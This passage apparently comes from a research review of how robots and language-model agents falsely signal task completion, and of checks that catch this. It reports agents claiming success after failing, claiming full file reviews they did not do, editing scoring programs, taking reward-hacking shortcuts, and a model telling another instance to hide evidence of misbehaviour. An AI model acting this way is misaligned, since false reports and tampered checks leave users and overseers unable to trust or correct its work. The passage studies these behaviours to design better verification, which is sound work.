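| Simulated tasks | Putting a square on a peg, moving a can, passing an object between two arms, hanging a tool | Ten long household tasks, and eight shorter ones in a second simulator |
| Real tasks | Folding a towel, cleaning up a spill | 13 tasks with one robot arm |
| Accuracy | Best balanced accuracy about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots | ROC-AUC of 77–78% on new simulated tasks and 81–82% on familiar ones |
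| Warning time | On average, before a successful run would have finished | Often early in the run, sometimes before the moment at which a person marked the failure |
| Tested on | Success or failure of the task | Success or failure of the task |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. The best earlier method reached 74% on SAFE's new tasks. One of SAFE's two versions adds up its estimates over time, so its score can only rise. Because the researchers compared the highest score in each run, this version might have an advantage if failed runs lasted longer than successful ones.

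FAIL-Detect's accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic because they average the best of several scores in each setting, and its tests on real robots used only about 50 runs. Its warnings are useful mainly for saving time, because an alarm that sounds before a typical run would have finished may come after the robot has dropped the object.

Both methods are less reliable when conditions change. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel at the start or used one of a new colour, thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. SAFE sets its thresholds on familiar tasks and applies them to new ones, where the conformal guarantee no longer strictly holds. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends SAFE by training and calibrating the detector for conditions unlike those in its training data, but it also predicts whether a run will eventually fail.

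#### Visible failure and false completion

FAIL-Detect and SAFE both tested whether their detectors could tell failed runs from successful ones. Neither set of results pairs the alarms with completion signals, so we can't tell how many false completion signals the detectors would catch. Some of the failures do resemble false completions. In two of SAFE's examples, the robot missed its grasp and went on to place an object it was not holding, and the detector raised an alarm. In one of FAIL-Detect's examples, the square ended up slightly tilted on its peg, which a loose completion condition might accept.

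FAIL-Detect may well do worse on false completions. It flags behaviour that differs from its training data, which came from people who really did the task. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on a loose completion condition may have reached the wrong ending thousands of times. If someone trains the detector on that policy's own "successes", it will classify a flipped brick as normal and raise no alarm.

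*From Language to Action* (2026) tested false completion directly. A language model controlled a simulated robot and called a tool to declare each task finished, and the researchers compared these declarations with the state of the simulator. All the models they tried reliably completed the simpler of two tasks, but results on the harder one varied, and models sometimes reported success after failing.

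### When "done" is a written claim

Language models now often work in a hierarchy, where one agent plans a job and passes parts of it to *subagents*, each of which ends by sending back a written report. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) points out that the software coordinating such agents recognises completion by markers in the messages. The software confirms that an agent reached a declared end state, not that its output is correct. It therefore checks only the termination condition, and any person or program that relies on the marker as proof of success has no completion condition.

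Most of these hierarchies are *prompted*. A developer tells a model in writing how to divide the work, but does not train the subagents on when to stop or the planner on which subgoals to choose. In a hierarchy trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding a false "done" would make it more common. The experiments below do not show how often this happens, because they cover only single agents and prompted hierarchies. Their models may have learned to overstate their success in earlier training, but they did not learn it from the prompt that sets up the hierarchy.

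#### How often agents report success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service conversations in which language-model agents changed bookings, processed returns or fixed phone problems. A program compared the final state of the database with what it should have been. A failed run counted as a false success if the agent said in its last message that it had completed the task. The last column of the table is not from the paper. It is based on the assumption that every successful run also ended with a claim of success, and it excludes failed runs whose last message was ambiguous.

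| Type of service | Runs | Failed runs | Failures reported as success | Claims of success that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

As in the stairs example, the last two columns differ because most runs succeed. In the first two settings, "done" would be correct about 88% of the time.

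False reports may have been so rare in the telecom tasks because the simulated customer could check the result independently, though Advani notes that more settings of this kind are needed to isolate the cause. The low rate is still encouraging for the independent test at the hand-over. In a second set of tasks, older models wrote their own status to a database, and they marked 76% of the failures with a recorded status as successes.

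A common safeguard is to have another language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent finished. The judges in this study did poorly, with none scoring above 0.65 on ROC-AUC (0.5 is guessing), even with the full task specification. They gave higher scores to conversations that ended in confident language, whatever the outcome. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It takes little enough computation to use for picking out conversations for a person to review, but it may stop working if the agents' style changes.

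#### Reviews that skip files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files that fitted easily within each model's context window. The instructions contained no pressure to finish or to conceal anything. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output, a very lenient standard. They ran 12 models on up to five reviews, for 1,140 runs in all.

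Agents did not open every file in 68% of runs. In these 774 incomplete reviews, they explicitly claimed a full review in 53% of cases, did not mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that opened every file.

Many of the agents used subagents without being told to, including Claude Sonnet 5 in 61 of 100 runs. In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation by six of the models. Agents covered more of the files when they had to delegate, but a large majority of the reviews they left incomplete were misleading.

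These figures are probably the closest to a rate of false completion reports by subagents, but they measure something slightly different. The researchers pooled the files read by the main agent and its subagents, then judged the final report. If that report was false, a subagent may have misled the main agent, or the main agent may have overstated an honest report. Smyth and colleagues cite documentation in which Anthropic acknowledges that its model Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. To tell which happened, an inspector would have to compare each subagent's report with the record of that subagent's actions.

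### When "done" is a passed test

In software work, the completion condition is often a set of tests that the new code must pass. Tests are more objective than a written claim of completion, but they can pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

In an audit of a widely used benchmark, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looked at 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because one of the company's models had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

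- 35.5% had tests that demanded particular details of implementation, such as a function name that the task never mentioned;
- 18.8% had tests for features that the task had not asked for;
- 5.1% had other faults.

Most of these flaws cause correct work to fail. The 59.4% should not be applied to the whole benchmark, because the audit selected problems that were hard for the model, but about 16% of all 500 problems would be affected even if the remaining 362 had no flaws. The audit did not measure how often wrong code passes. It found that models from several companies could reproduce the original solutions to some problems from memory, so a pass did not always show that a model had worked out the fix. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but The Decoder later reported that the company had withdrawn this recommendation after finding flaws in about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks.

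#### When the agent can edit the test

A test gives even less assurance if the agent can change it. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked language-model agents to improve a machine-learning model. The agents could edit the program that calculated the model's score. Without being told to, they changed the scoring or the reporting of the score in half of the episodes.

This rate is hard to generalise. The two language models were small and old, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Any edit to the scoring program counted as an attempt to tamper, whatever its purpose. The rate was one half for both models, and two agent designs each accounted for half of the episodes, so one design may have edited the program every time and the other never.

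Computing the score from a clean copy outside the folder made all such edits ineffective, almost by definition, because the trusted score replaced whatever the agent had reported. This is still the right arrangement for a completion test, but it didn't protect the test data. In separate runs, scripted attacks still succeeded every time by using data reserved for the final test, until the researchers blocked access to that data too. Protecting the score added about 25–31% to the running time of ordinary agents.

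The reported score can differ from the trusted one without tampering. With a control agent that made no changes, the two scores disagreed in 11 of 240 unprotected episodes. Atinafu and Cohen label such disagreements inconclusive unless the record also contains an edit or a forbidden file access.

Newer models also take improper shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks, and two language-model judges classified 57% of all runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 21% to 76% across agents.

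#### One model, three measurements

An evaluation's result can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts improper completions. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

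| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure treats those passes as unintended completions, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had not found a shortcut. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which makes the estimate highly uncertain. The figures also depend on how many cheating attempts METR detected, because an undetected one counts as a success in every row.

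### Checking a subagent before accepting its work

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) builds checks into a prompted hierarchy. Each subtask can have several verification functions, and it counts as complete only if its output passes all of them. Some functions are short programs that return an exact error message. Others are questions for a language model, which returns a verdict and suggests corrections. If any check fails, a coordinator handles the error.

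The language-model checks use the same model and tools as the subagent that did the work, so they are likely to share some of its mistakes. A separate model or a program would be a more independent test. When every check must pass, adding checks also causes more good work to be rejected, as with the robot's four alarms.

The hand-over checks for robots carry over quite easily. Suppose, in a constructed example, that a subagent has to review 20 files and correct a program. Before accepting its "done", the coordinating software could:

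- compare the report with the subagent's record of actions, and hold the signal back if the record shows that it opened only 17 files;
- run the tests from a copy that the subagent cannot edit, on the final version of the program;
- confirm that the output exists in the form that the next subagent needs;
- compare the number of actions with the usual range, since a review of 20 files in two actions deserves a closer look.

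Checking file coverage requires no judgement about intent or quality. Smyth and colleagues calculated it from the record alone and needed a judge only for the wording of the report. The check catches skipped files but not careless reading, because a file counts as opened even if the subagent saw only one line. A search across the whole folder could therefore make a hasty review look complete, unless the software also measures how much of each file was read.

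The record has to come from the software that runs the subagents rather than from the agents' own reports. METR reports that in some incidents OpenAI shared with it, the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a planner can influence what its subagents report, agreement between their reports is weak evidence that the work is done.
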